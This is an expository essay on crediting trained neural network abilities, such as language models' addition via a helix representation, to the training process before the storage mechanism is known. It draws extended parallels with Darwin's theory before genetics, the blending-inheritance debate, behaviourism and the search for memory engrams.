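# Explaining what a trained AI system can do before knowing how it stores the ability

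## What does it mean to credit a capability to training?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, its weights. Engineers don't write these numbers by hand. They set up a training process, which combines data, an objective, a network design, a procedure for changing the weights and some random choices. The result is a network that can translate, write code or do arithmetic. We can explain these abilities by looking at the process that produced the weights, or at the weights themselves and the computation they carry out. A training explanation accounts for a capability by citing the training process, without describing the storage mechanism, which is the internal structure by which the weights hold the capability and produce the behaviour.

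"Capability" here means a kind of task that a model (a trained network) can do reliably under stated conditions. It is broader than a score on one benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). For example, a model that gets fifty listed sums right may have memorised them, whereas being able to add whole numbers below 100 includes adding pairs that were not in its training data.

### Weights, loss and the update rule

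A network consists of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results, applies a fixed function to the total, and passes the output to the next layer. The architecture is the number of neurons and the way they connect. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can do entirely different things.

Training needs a measure of error. The loss is a number that measures how far the network's output lies from the desired one. The gradient is a list with one entry for each weight, and each entry gives the slope of the loss as that weight changes. If every weight moves a little way against its slope, the loss falls. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write the rule in a form that amounts to this:

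new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry for that weight

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step.

Suppose a network with two weights, w₁ and w₂, is trained to add two numbers, a and b, by computing w₁a + w₂b. Both weights start at 0.5, so when a is 2 and b is 3, the network outputs 2.5 instead of 5. The squared-error loss is 6.25, and the gradient entries are −10 and −15. At a learning rate of 0.01, one update changes the weights to 0.6 and 0.65, which raises the output to 3.15 and lowers the loss to about 3.4. If training continues with many different pairs of small numbers, both weights settle at 1. If it uses only 2 + 3, they settle near 0.88 and 1.08, which gives the right answer for 2 + 3 but about 9.9 for 10 + 1. Both runs use the same objective and update rule, so the difference in the final weights comes from the data.

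In this toy case, anybody can see how the finished network stores the ability to add by reading its weights. Both equal 1, so the output is a + b. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model this way.

A real run repeats the update many times, usually on a batch of examples at once. Along the way, engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The run also involves random choices, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. A number called the seed determines these choices, so they are the same in a second run with the same seed.

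Language models are usually trained in several stages. In pretraining, engineers train the model to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text. If a web page contains "17 + 25 = 42", the loss falls when the model gives 42 a higher probability, as with any other text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as worked answers to arithmetic questions. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or program scores them, and the updates make high-scoring outputs more likely. All three stages ordinarily change the same weights, using some version of the same update rule.

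### Three questions about a model that adds

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) tested three language models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Llama3.1-8B answered 98.0% correctly, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. By any reasonable standard, Llama can do this kind of addition, and the other two can do it less reliably.

A language model's ability to add might come from the sums in its pretraining text, the objective of next-token prediction, the architecture, or some combination. These are hard to separate in a large model, so researchers often train small ones, where they choose every example. *Assign and Add* (2026) studies a small transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) that learned modular addition, in which totals wrap round like the hours on a clock. The researchers kept about 30% of the 3,481 (59²)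 possible pairs of numbers out of training, so a correct answer on one of those pairs cannot come from having seen it.

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, made the same kind of check on a related task: rewriting a number in another base and finding a chosen digit of the result. Three networks with different seeds averaged 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were absent from training. The researchers ran this test first, to see whether the networks solved the task well enough to be worth analyzing internally. At that stage they had good evidence that training had produced an ability, but no account of how the weights stored it. They also note that the numbers ran only from 0 to 999, so success on the test does not prove that the networks have a fully general method.

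**How do the weights store it?** Kantamneni and Tegmark give an unusually detailed answer for language models. They found that all three models represent a number as a point on a generalised helix, which is a position along a line together with a position on each of four dials. The dials complete a turn every 2, 5, 10 and 100 steps. In symbols, the model's internal state for a number a is roughly a fixed matrix applied to the list

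a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

On the ten-step dial, 37 sits seven tenths of the way round, as do 7 and 47. Adding 25 turns the dial two and a half times, to the two-tenths mark, so the last digit of the answer is 2. The numbers 62 and 162 have the same reading on all four dials, but their positions along the line differ. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining the helices for the two numbers into the helix for the answer, a procedure that earlier work had named the "Clock" algorithm.

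To check that GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran it on one sum, replaced its internal state for one of the numbers with the helix version of a number from another sum, and measured how far the output moved towards the other sum's answer. The helix recovered most of the effect of substituting the full internal state (7.21 against 8.34 on their scale), while a polynomial with the same number of terms recovered much less (3.09). This is good evidence for the helix in addition, but it doesn't settle how the model does arithmetic in general. On three of five other numerical tasks, including integer division, the helix did worse than a generic statistical summary. Kantamneni and Tegmark also cite a rival claim by Nikankin and colleagues that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics in particular neurons rather than a definite algorithm. Whichever account is right,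 a helix is a property of the finished weights, and finding one doesn't show which passages of text led GPT-J to form it.

**How does the ability pass to another model?** The simplest way is to copy the file of weights, which can be done without answering either of the other questions. The copy adds as well as the original and makes the same mistakes. Further training preserves the ability less reliably, because the update rule changes whichever weights lower the new loss, including weights that addition depends on. An engineer can also train a second model on the first one's outputs, which researchers call distillation. If GPT-J is the teacher, the second model receives only its answers (about one in five of them wrong), not its weights, and has to form its own way of producing them, which may or may not be a helix.

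### Proximate and ultimate causes

Biologists have older terms for separating such questions. In 1961 Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, the structures and processes at work in an organism now, from ultimate causes. *The Proximate–Ultimate Distinction and Evolutionary Developmental biology*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, quotes his description of ultimate causes as "causes that have a history". *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* retells his example of a warbler that began its migration from his New Hampshire porch on the night of 25 August. The ultimate explanation for its departure is that ancestors with the same heritable behaviour reproduced successfully, while a proximate explanation would cite the bird's physiology that night.

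According to Laland, Sterelny and colleagues in *Cause and effect in biology revisited*, Mayr held that the two kinds of cause answer different questions and are not alternatives. The same is true of networks. An account of GPT-J's pretraining does not compete with an account of the helix, and someone can have good grounds for one while knowing nothing of the other, much as Darwin had good grounds for natural selection without a sound theory of heredity.

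In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, who studied animal behaviour, divided the matter further into four questions. *Tinbergen's four questions* (Nesse, 2018) gives the current terms for them as mechanism, ontogeny (development within one lifetime), phylogeny (evolutionary history) and adaptive significance. Nesse counts the first two as proximate and the last two as evolutionary.

It is less obvious where training belongs. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) adapts Tinbergen's list to AI and puts training data, architecture and hyperparameters (settings that engineers choose, such as the learning rate) under development. On Nesse's sorting, training is therefore proximate. By Mayr's wording, it looks ultimate, because it is a cause with a history, complete before the model answers any questions. Training resembles development in that one network changes over time, with no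 population or offspring, but it also resembles selection because performance on an objective steers each change.

Most of the trouble comes from the biological terms "proximate cause" and "ultimate cause". According to *Review of From Darwin to Derrida by David Haig*, Haig argues that they conflate the distinction between immediate and historical causes with the distinction between mechanism and function. The biologists whom *More on how and why* quotes disagree about what "ultimate causation" means, even when they defend the term. For networks, the useful distinction is between immediate and historical causes. A training explanation cites historical causes and need not say what the ability is for. An explanation such as "because the developers wanted a model that could add" is about function. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) draws much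 the same distinction using Aristotle's causes, treating the optimisation process as the efficient cause of a network's solution and the underlying algorithm as its formal cause.

### Learning opacity

The comparison with biology breaks down over access. Nobody recorded the lives of the warbler's ancestors, whereas an engineer can record every step of a training run. Apply the update rule N times, with a constant learning rate, and the history of any one weight is

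final weight = starting weight − learning rate × (sum of that weight's gradient entries over the N steps).

The physical chain from data to ability is complete, and each term in the sum comes from known examples. Storing every term would take a lot of space (6 billion weights at two bytes each take up 12 gigabytes per saved step), but an engineer who has kept the seed, data and code can rerun training and inspect any step, with small differences from hardware rounding.

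Stein and Raidl use the term learning opacity for the situation in which even designers with full access to the learning process do not understand how the weights evolve or why certain phenomena appear during training. They trace this opacity to properties that network training shares with complex natural systems. One of these is feedback. The gradient entry for a single weight depends on the current values of all the others, and changing that weight alters the gradient for the rest, so no term in the sum above means much on its own.

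Training is also sensitive to its starting point and its data, in ways that experts cannot foresee. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which one parameter of the distribution of starting weights determined whether a network converged, and another in which the choice of starting distribution changed the test error by up to 12%. Koh and Liang changed one training image too slightly for the eye to detect, and the network trained on the altered set reversed its predictions on 16 of 30 test images. In these cases, experts lack what Stein and Raidl call pragmatic understanding, the ability to anticipate roughly what a choice will do without working through the calculation.

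They conclude that some of this opacity may be irreducible, since a learning process without these properties would be a different kind of process. I give that conclusion less weight than the examples.

The examples come from supervised learning (training on inputs with correct labels), largely with image classifiers. They show that experts cannot predict fine-grained outcomes by inspecting a set-up. Coarser regularities may still exist, and Stein and Raidl name coarse-graining as a promising route. One such regularity appears in *Shattered Compositionality* (2026), where transformers that learned to add four numbers mastered the digits from most to least significant, the reverse of the order schools teach. Changing the seed shifted the timing slightly but didn't change the order, and researchers could find this without following individual weights.

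### Lillicrap and Kording on compressibility

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that people best understand a network through its learning rule, objective and architecture rather than through its trained weights. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and teachers explain such code to students every year. The trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can work out from inspecting them how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording recommend that neuroscientists study brains the same way, through learning rules, objectives and architectures.

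Lillicrap and Kording's argument rests on the premise that, so far at least, meaningfully understanding a system has required a compact description of it. Tic-tac-toe has such a description. There are 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found anything comparable for Go, which they estimate has about 10¹⁶⁰⁰ reasonably probable games (800 moves with 100 possibilities each). They describe the rules of good play as heavy-tailed, meaning that after any small number of rules, the remaining ones still carry a lot of information about how to play better. A network that plays Go well has to hold all that information, and a player following a much shorter description would play worse.

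Knowledge of everyday objects also comes from the world, through the data. No general principle implies that balloons are made of rubber or foil, or that children and clowns often hold them. Attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, had stalled at around 100,000 parameters, and people could not understand even the shrunken networks.

Addition, like tic-tac-toe, is on the simple side of this divide, because one rule gives all 10,000 answers. Finding a helix therefore doesn't refute Lillicrap and Kording, who expect good models wherever the world is simple.

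A more serious difficulty is that the compact part of training explains less than their argument suggests. Much the same code can produce a network that adds or one that sorts cats from dogs, depending on the data, which they class as incompressible. The code helps explain why networks learn at all, but it explains much less about why a given network can add. Learning opacity adds to the difficulty, because a person can understand every line of the code and still be unable to predict what happens when it runs.

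### The case for looking inside

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal mechanisms of networks, think an explanation should go beyond the training recipe. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) put it in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, people specify how models learn, not what they learn. Two models can give the same answers on a test while one relies on a robust method and the other on a shortcut that fails when conditions change. If both came from the same recipe with different seeds, neither their answers nor the recipe would reveal the difference. Small transformers that learned modular addition did so in different ways. Kantamneni and Tegmark report that earlier researchers found the Clock algorithm in some and a different one, "Pizza", in others. An engineer who wants to remove one capability without damaging the others may also need to know which components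 hold it.

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that mechanisms nest inside one another. A biologist may treat a neuron's firing as a simple step in one explanation and break it down into ion channels in another, and neither level is the true one. Similarly, the best way to decompose a network depends on whether the researcher wants to predict it, control it or detect when it is deceiving. If that is right, an explanation of how a model adds need not compress the whole model, and a description that performs the task as well as the model does is one standard of understanding among several. Lillicrap and Kording partly agree. They grant that a lossy description can help with prediction, but deny that it could perform as well as the original in a complicated domain.

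The evidence has also changed since 2019, when Lillicrap and Kording could write that nobody familiar with the available methods would claim a good understanding of AlexNet, AlphaGo or GPT-2. Researchers have since found circuits, sets of components that carry out a particular computation, for several narrow tasks, including one in GPT-2. By mid-2024 they were using sparse autoencoders, an automated method for splitting a network's internal activity into separate features, to extract millions of features from models with billions of weights. Barez and colleagues also suggest that it may be possible to recover knowledge that a chess or Go model has found on its own. That bears on Lillicrap and Kording's hard case, but recovering a handful of ideas is compatible with a heavy-tailed list of rules, in which each recovered rule is genuine and the rest still matter.

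Lillicrap and Kording proposed a test of their own pessimism. A useful "intermediate language" for networks would let a programmer write a strong Go player or image classifier directly, without any learning. Finding millions of features falls well short of that. So does the helix, which describes how GPT-J represents two numbers and their sum but not how to write its 6 billion weights. Barez and colleagues still see a gap between what models can do and what people understand about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

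## How did biology explain inherited and learned traits before it knew how they were stored?

Natural selection works only if offspring resemble their parents, but nobody knew why they do when Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. Darwin called the laws of inheritance "quite unknown" in the first four editions and "for the most part unknown" in the 1869 edition, according to Darwin Online's comparison of editions. Similarly, psychologists could later produce and predict learned behaviour in animals without knowing what had changed in the brain.

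### What Darwin could show in 1859

Darwin needed to show that traits are inherited more than he needed to know the laws of inheritance. A father and child may share a peculiarity because the same conditions acted on both, so he turned to rare peculiarities, such as albinism and prickly skin. Suppose that, among people who all seem to live alike, one in a million has a certain skin condition. If inheritance played no part, the child of an affected parent would also have a one-in-a-million chance of it, and hardly anyone would meet such a pair. Yet everyone had heard of families with several cases. Darwin concluded that coincidence could hardly explain them, and that if children inherit rare peculiarities, they may well inherit common ones too.

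The rest of the argument used things that anybody could observe. Animals and plants vary, they pass on at least some of their variations, and they produce more young than can survive. Variations that help their owners survive and breed should therefore become more common. Darwin opened the book with domesticated animals and plants, which selective breeding had changed dramatically (Charlesworth and Edwards, 2018, *A century of variance*). Pigeon fanciers had done this without a theory of heredity. The later chapters deal with geology, geography, taxonomy, morphology and embryology, according to the summary in Darwin Online's *Darwin's Origin of species, first edition (1859)*. They contain facts that common descent explains well, such as the resemblance between island species and those of the nearest mainland.

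Many independent kinds of evidence supported common descent. The case for selection in the wild, which nobody had yet observed, was narrower and depended on an analogy with breeding and on reasoning about survival. This difference mattered later, when many biologists continued to accept common descent but doubted selection.

In 1862 Darwin came across *Angraecum sesquipedale*, an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a spur nearly 30 cm long. He reasoned that something must pollinate the flower and that only an insect with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar could do it, so he predicted that a moth with such a tongue lived in Madagascar. Naturalists found one more than four decades later, after Darwin's death. In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) use this case as an example of scientific prediction.

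The moth is weaker support for natural selection than it may seem, because the prediction follows from the flower's need for a pollinator, and someone who believed that God had designed the orchid could have made it too. Natural selection adds an account of how the two lengths grew. Moths with longer tongues got more nectar, and flowers with deeper spurs made the moths push in far enough to pick up pollen, so each favoured greater length in the other. Whether this also explains why one particular moth has a long tongue is a separate dispute. Darwin could give this account without knowing how moths inherit their tongues.

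### Pangenesis and Galton's rabbits

Darwin proposed pangenesis as a "provisional hypothesis" to explain how traits are inherited in *The Variation of Animals and Plants under Domestication* (1868). He suggested that every part of the body throws off tiny particles called gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs and pass to the offspring. Each gemmule would then help form the kind of part it came from.

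The hypothesis could account for many observations. Under it, a child resembles both parents because it receives gemmules from both. A grandmother's trait can reappear in a grandchild because some gemmules lie dormant for a generation. A blacksmith's arms, strengthened by work, throw off altered gemmules, so his children may inherit some of that strength. Darwin, like many naturalists of his time, accepted that traits acquired this way could be inherited.

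Darwin's cousin Francis Galton tested pangenesis between 1869 and 1871, hoping to confirm it. He transfused blood between rabbits of different breeds, then bred them and examined their young. If gemmules travelled in the blood, some of the young should have had features of the donor's breed. Galton found no sign of this. Darwin replied in the journal *Nature* that he had never mentioned blood, and that his hypothesis also applied to plants and single-celled animals, which have none. This was true, though he admitted that he too had missed the difficulty when he first heard of the experiments. His reply made pangenesis harder to test, because researchers no longer knew where to look for gemmules.

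Galton's result was evidence against pangenesis but not against natural selection. Selection requires offspring to resemble their parents, but it doesn't matter whether gemmules or something else produces the resemblance. Other assumptions about heredity did cause problems for the theory of natural selection.

### Jenkin's objection

In June 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin anonymously published a long review called *The Origin of Species* in the *North British Review*. He granted most of Darwin's facts but attacked his reasoning. Morris (1994) reports that Darwin came to think the review was the most valuable critique of his book he had read.

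Jenkin distinguished two kinds of variation. Every hare has legs a little longer or shorter than average, and he agreed that selection could make hares faster by acting on such common differences. But he thought new organs and habits would have to begin with "sports", rare individuals that differ sharply from the rest, and he calculated what would happen to one.

If a million creatures are born and ten thousand survive to breed, an ordinary creature has a 1 in 100 chance of surviving. A sport with twice that chance, 1 in 50, will still probably die young. If it survives, it has to mate with an ordinary creature, and Jenkin assumed that their young would be intermediate. The sport's 100% advantage would then fall to 50% in its children, 25% in its grandchildren and 12.5% in the generation after that. Within a few more generations it would be too small to matter.

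Jenkin saw that the argument depended on how much of the advantage descendants inherited. If every descendant kept it in full, he wrote, they would soon replace the old species, as Darwin required. He rejected this possibility because it seemed to contradict ordinary experience, in which children fall somewhere between their parents.

His arithmetic had a flaw even on his own assumption. Each child has two parents, so in a population of constant size, each animal leaves two surviving young on average. The sport's descendants therefore double in number while the advantage of each one halves, and the total doesn't shrink away. Rogers (2015), in *Rate of Adaptive Evolution under Blending Inheritance*, works out what remains. If a single individual with fitness 1 + *s* times the normal appears in a population of *N*, the average fitness of the population eventually rises by a proportion of about

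2*s*² / *N*

A. S. Davis had derived this result in 1871 for *s* = 1, Jenkin's case of a doubled advantage, but almost nobody noticed for over a century. The sport would have a lasting effect, contrary to what Jenkin claimed, but a very small one. In a population of 10,000, even a doubled advantage would raise average fitness by only 0.02%.

Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace, who had arrived at natural selection independently, answered Jenkin in another way. *Alfred Russel Wallace's Darwinian Opposition to Eugenics* recounts that Darwin conceded in the 1869 edition that a single variation had a very poor chance of spreading. He added that useful variations often recur in many individuals, because similar bodies react in similar ways to the same influences. This is a fair answer about single variations, or "sports", but it does not solve the problem, because blending wears away common variation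 as well.

### Where the variation goes

R. A. Fisher, a statistician and geneticist, opened *The Genetical Theory of Natural Selection* (1930) with this larger problem. Historians disagree about how much of it to credit to Jenkin. Jenkin wrote of intermediate offspring, but he followed the fate of a single sport (an individual with a sudden, marked variation), whereas Fisher looked at the variation in a whole population.

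Fisher measured variation by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose that the parents' heights are X and Y, that parents pair at random, and that each child's height is exactly halfway between the two. If the variance among parents is V, then the variance among children is

variance of (X + Y)/2 = (V + V)/4 = V/2

The variance halves again in each later generation, to V/4, then V/8. After ten generations, about 0.1% of it (1/1,024) is left.

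Particulate inheritance, which Gregor Mendel had found in peas, works instead through separate units that pass unchanged from parent to child. In a large imaginary population of plants, half are 10 cm tall and half are 20 cm. Their height depends only on one gene. Two "tall" copies give 20 cm, two "short" copies give 10 cm, and one of each gives 15 cm. The plants mate at random.

| Generation | Variance under blending (cm²) | Variance under particulate inheritance (cm²) |
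|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 |
| 1 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 6.25 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 3.13 | 12.5 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 12.5 |

The first generation is the same under both theories. A quarter of the plants are 10 cm tall, half are 15 cm and a quarter are 20 cm. The variance falls because the starting population had no plants of medium height. A gardener who stopped here could easily think that heights blend.

The theories differ from the second generation on. If heights blend, two 15 cm plants have only 15 cm offspring, and the short and tall forms become rarer. If the units stay separate, the same two plants have offspring of 10, 15 and 20 cm in the ratio 1:2:1. Half the gene copies in the population are still "tall" copies, so the variance stays at 12.5. In a real population of *N* plants, chance removes about 1 part in 2*N* of the variance per generation, or 0.005% for 10,000 plants, while blending removes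 half.

Selection can only act on differences between individuals, so this loss would nearly stop it. In Rogers's formula, selection raises average fitness within a generation by the variance in fitness divided by the average. If the first round of selection raises fitness by 1% and the variance then halves each round, the next rounds add about 0.5%, 0.25% and so on. The total never reaches 2%, so the enormous stretch of time Darwin relied on would not help.

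New variation could offset the loss from blending only if each generation produced an amount equal to half the variance present. Fisher thought that accepting blending had shaped Darwin's views on the causes of variation without Darwin noticing. Someone who believed in blending had good reason to look for that much new variation in climate, food and the use and disuse of organs. According to Wimsatt, Fisher concluded that Darwinism was safe only with Mendelian inheritance.

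Rogers also compares the speed of evolution under blending and Mendelian inheritance. In a population of 10,000, a new mutation that gives its carriers a 1% advantage raises average fitness by about 2 parts in 100 million under blending. Under Mendelian inheritance, the mutation usually disappears, but it has about a 2% chance of spreading to everybody, which would raise average fitness by 2%. The expected gain is therefore 4 parts in 10,000, or 20,000 times the gain under blending. In general, the ratio is 2*N*, where *N* is the population size.

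The comparison assumes that equally many mutations arise under both theories, which a Victorian naturalist might not have accepted. Another famous objection to Darwin was that the earth seemed too young for so much evolution. Physicists of his day thought it was not much more than 100 million years old. Rogers points out that they were wrong by a factor of between 10 and 100, which is much less than the error that came from the period's theory of heredity.

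The missing mechanism therefore threatened Darwin's theory. Biologists filled the gap with an assumption that seemed obvious. The objection that followed was largely sound if the assumption was true, so a wrong assumption about how traits are stored can make a correct theory look refuted.

Biologists had some evidence against the assumption that inherited traits blend. Darwin told Wallace in 1866 that he had crossed two differently coloured sweet peas and got both colours, with nothing in between, from the same pod. Mendel owned a German translation of Darwin's *Variation* and, according to *Mendel and Darwin*, marked passages describing results that Darwin could not explain but Mendel's own theory could. One described a cross whose offspring had either pure white or pure yellow flowers, with white more common. According to Discover, Fisher thought biologists should have inferred separate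 hereditary units from the amount of variation in every species, because blending would have removed that variation long ago.

### The eclipse of Darwinism

Within a few years of 1859, most scientists accepted that species had evolved. Far fewer accepted natural selection as the main cause, and support for it fell further from the 1880s to about 1920. *Population epigenetics*, a 2026 review, describes biologists gradually abandoning natural selection for Lamarckian and other ideas. The biologist Julian Huxley later called this period "the eclipse of Darwinism".

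Several alternatives to natural selection attracted serious support. Neo-Lamarckians thought that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Supporters of orthogenesis believed that species evolve along fixed paths set by internal laws. Others held that evolution moves in jumps. *The case against simplistic genetic explanations of evolution* quotes Galton's view that it "proceeds by jerks", through successive sports (sudden, large variations). By 1907 the entomologist Vernon Kellogg, who supported natural selection, was describing the theory as seriously discredited among biologists.

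Heredity was not the only reason natural selection lost support. Critics also pointed to gaps in the fossil record, the supposed age of the earth and organs with no apparent use. But common descent kept its support, which suggests that heredity mattered, because selection depends on whether parental traits blend and common descent does not.

### From Mendel to DNA

Mendel published his work on peas in 1866 to little notice. When he crossed round-seeded plants with wrinkled-seeded ones, all of the first generation had round seeds, but about a quarter of the next generation had wrinkled seeds again. According to *From natural theology to the extended synthesis*, Hugo de Vries, Carl Correns and Erich von Tschermak independently reached the same results in 1900.

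Mendel's theory at first seemed to make matters worse for Darwin. Mendel's peas differed in sharp, visible ways, and de Vries argued, largely from what he saw in evening primroses, that new species arise in sudden jumps. The biometricians, who measured traits such as human height, found smooth variation and doubted that Mendel's units could produce it. So for some years biologists used the right theory of inheritance to argue against gradual selection.

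The statistician Udny Yule showed in 1902 that several genes acting together could produce smooth variation. Fisher worked this out fully in 1918. *The outstanding scientist, R.A. Fisher* explains how he showed that many hereditary factors, together with non-genetic influences, could account for the resemblances between relatives in traits like height. Ten genes that each add a little to a plant's height give 21 possible heights, and differences in soil and weather blur the steps between them.

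The same reasoning answered another of Jenkin's objections. In his review, which The Victorian Web reprints, he argued that breeders make fast progress at first and then slow down, as they had with racehorses, so every species must have a limit to its variation. From 1906 William Castle selected rats for larger or smaller stripes on their backs, and in five generations he moved the stripes well outside the range of the original animals. Selection can do this when many genes affect a trait. If ten genes affect a plant's height and half of all gene copies are "tall" ones, only about one plant in a million has all twenty tall copies, so a field of a few thousand plants will probably contain none. Selection makes the tall copies more common, and plants with all twenty appear. Limits do exist, but they may lie far beyond anything in the starting population.

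By 1930, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright had shown mathematically that selection could work on Mendelian genes. In 1942 Julian Huxley named the combined theory "the modern synthesis". None of them knew what a gene was made of. In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty showed that DNA from one strain of bacteria could permanently change another. Further experiments and the discovery of the double helix in 1953 persuaded most doubters that genes were made of DNA. According to Discover, biologists had worked with the gene as an abstraction for more than 50 years before they could identify the molecule with any confidence.

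Fisher needed only one fact about the storage mechanism to reconcile Darwin with Mendel: its units pass to the next generation without mixing. Breeding experiments could establish this. Chemistry later explained how cells copy genes and why mutations happen, but biologists could develop the theory of selection without it.

| Darwin's claim | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Species descend from common ancestors | Survived |
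| Natural selection is the main cause of adaptation | Survived, after decades of doubt |
| Selection works mostly on small differences | Survived, with many genes of small effect behind them |
| Rare sports play no part in evolution | Mostly survived, though single mutations of large effect do sometimes spread |
| Offspring blend their parents' traits | Replaced by separate hereditary units |
| Gemmules carry traits from every part of the body | Abandoned |
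| Children inherit the effects of use and disuse | Abandoned as a general cause of adaptation |

The claims biologists gave up are all about how organisms store traits and pass them on. Darwin had no correct account of inheritance in 1859, but he could treat it as an observed fact, and he was right to credit selection.

### Learning without a theory of storage

The behaviourists, who dominated American psychology for much of the first half of the twentieth century, wanted to explain behaviour by what an animal had experienced and to leave its inner workings out. Unlike Darwin, they mostly did not regret the gap this left in their theory. B. F. Skinner, the best known of them, defended this approach in a 1950 article, *Are Theories of Learning Necessary?* He expected physiologists to describe the nervous system eventually, but he did not think psychologists should wait for them or invent inner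 causes in the meantime.

Skinner put a hungry rat in a box with a lever that released food. The food reinforced pressing, meaning that the rat pressed more often afterwards. He found that an experimenter could predict a good deal about the rat's behaviour from its history of reinforcement. If only the first press after each minute brought food, the rat paused after eating and then pressed faster as the minute ran out. If only some presses brought food, at irregular points, the rat kept pressing longer after the food stopped than a rat that had received food every time. Any other laboratory could check these predictions.

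Some experiments showed that reinforcement could not explain all learning. In 1930 Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let one group of rats wander through a maze for ten days without food at the end. They put food there from the eleventh day, and by the twelfth these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food from the beginning. The rats must have learned much of the maze before they got any reward. The food made them use what they already knew, so anyone who dated the learning by counting rewards would have dated it too late.

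In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), Skinner extended his account to human language. Noam Chomsky attacked the book in a review two years later, mainly objecting that Skinner's terms lost their meaning outside the laboratory. In a Skinner box, anyone can identify the stimulus and the reinforcement. But suppose a man looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Skinner would say that subtle properties of the painting controlled the response. Chomsky replied that the man might just as well have said that it was hanging too low, or that it clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner could name a property of the painting to match each response, but only after hearing it, so his explanation could not predict what the man would say.

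Chomsky also pointed out that children produce and understand sentences they have never heard, often without anyone carefully rewarding them. He argued that to predict what an animal or a person will do, we need to know how it processes information as well as what has happened to it. Kenneth MacCorquodale, a behaviourist, replied in 1970 that Skinner had offered a hypothesis about language for others to test, and that Chomsky had blamed him for views he did not hold. MacCorquodale's reply is partly fair, but it does not answer the complaint about explanations that come after the fact.

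Biderman and colleagues list behaviourism, along with medicine before germ theory, as a case where people learned to intervene before they understood why their interventions worked. Sailors who ate lemons to prevent scurvy belong in the same group. In their view, practical success hid the lack of a known mechanism. This reasonably describes Skinner's *Verbal Behavior*, but it is less fair to his work with rats, because the regularities he measured still hold. Chomsky's criticism applies to the claims Skinner made that went beyond those regularities.

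### The search for the memory trace

While the behaviourists studied learning without examining the brain, Karl Lashley spent about thirty years looking for the engram, the physical trace that a memory leaves. He trained rats to run mazes, removed part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and tested them again. If one patch of cortex stored the memory of the maze, removing it should have destroyed that memory. *In Search of the Engram* (1950) reports that he found no such patch. Rats did worse when he removed more of the cortex, but which part he removed made little difference.

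Lashley didn't doubt that learning happened, since his rats had plainly learned the maze. His failure to find where the memory was stored was evidence against some ideas about storage, but it didn't cast doubt on the effect of training. The memory may also have left definite traces that he missed. A rat can find its way by sight, smell and touch, so it may store a route in several places, and Lashley looked mainly in the cortex. In the 1950s, a patient known as H.M. lost most of his ability to form new memories of events after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus, a structure deeper in the brain.

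Researchers then turned to synapses, the junctions through which one nerve cell affects another. In 1949 Donald Hebb had suggested that learning strengthens a connection when one cell repeatedly helps to make another fire. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo found a similar strengthening in the hippocampus of anaesthetised rabbits. They gave a bundle of nerve fibres a rapid burst of electrical pulses and then tested it with single ones. In 15 of 18 rabbits, the cells at the other end responded more strongly than before. The effect, called long-term potentiation, lasted from half an hour to ten hours. The rabbits were unconscious and learned nothing, so the experiment could show only that synapses can change in a way that might support learning. Better evidence of a link to learning came in 1986, when Richard Morris and colleagues gave rats a drug that blocks this potentiation, and the rats had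 trouble learning where a hidden platform lay in a pool of water.

### Switching a memory on with light

By 2012 researchers could mark the cells that were active while an animal learned something and turn them on again later. Xu Liu, Steve Ramirez and colleagues did this in *Optogenetic stimulation of a hippocampal engram activates fear recall*. They altered mice so that cells in part of the hippocampus made a light-sensitive protein when active, unless the mice had a certain drug in their food.

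The mice first got used to one chamber while on the drug, so their cells were not marked there. The researchers then took away the drug and gave the mice electric shocks to the feet in a second chamber, which marked the cells that were active at the time. Finally, they restored the drug, put the mice back in the first chamber and shone light into the hippocampus through an optical fibre. The mice froze in fear, although they had never been shocked in that chamber. They froze much less when the light was off. Mice whose marked cells came from an experience without shocks did not react this way to the light, and neither did mice that lacked the light-sensitive protein. So the fear did not come from the light itself or from activating just any group of hippocampal cells.

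A year later, the same laboratory created a false memory. The researchers marked the cells that were active while mice were in a harmless chamber, then reactivated those cells while shocking the mice somewhere else. The mice later froze in the harmless chamber but not in an unfamiliar one.

These results go far beyond what Lashley's experiments achieved. They show that activity in a small group of cells is enough to bring back a learned fear, but not how those cells store it.

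In 2015, Tomás Ryan and colleagues marked the cells, shocked the mice, and then gave them a drug that stops cells from making new proteins. The next day, the mice no longer froze in the chamber where they had received the shocks, and their marked cells lacked the strengthened synapses that such cells normally have. But the mice froze when light turned those cells on, so the memory had survived without the stronger synapses. Ryan and colleagues proposed that the pattern of connections between the cells stores the memory, and that stronger synapses help the animal retrieve it.

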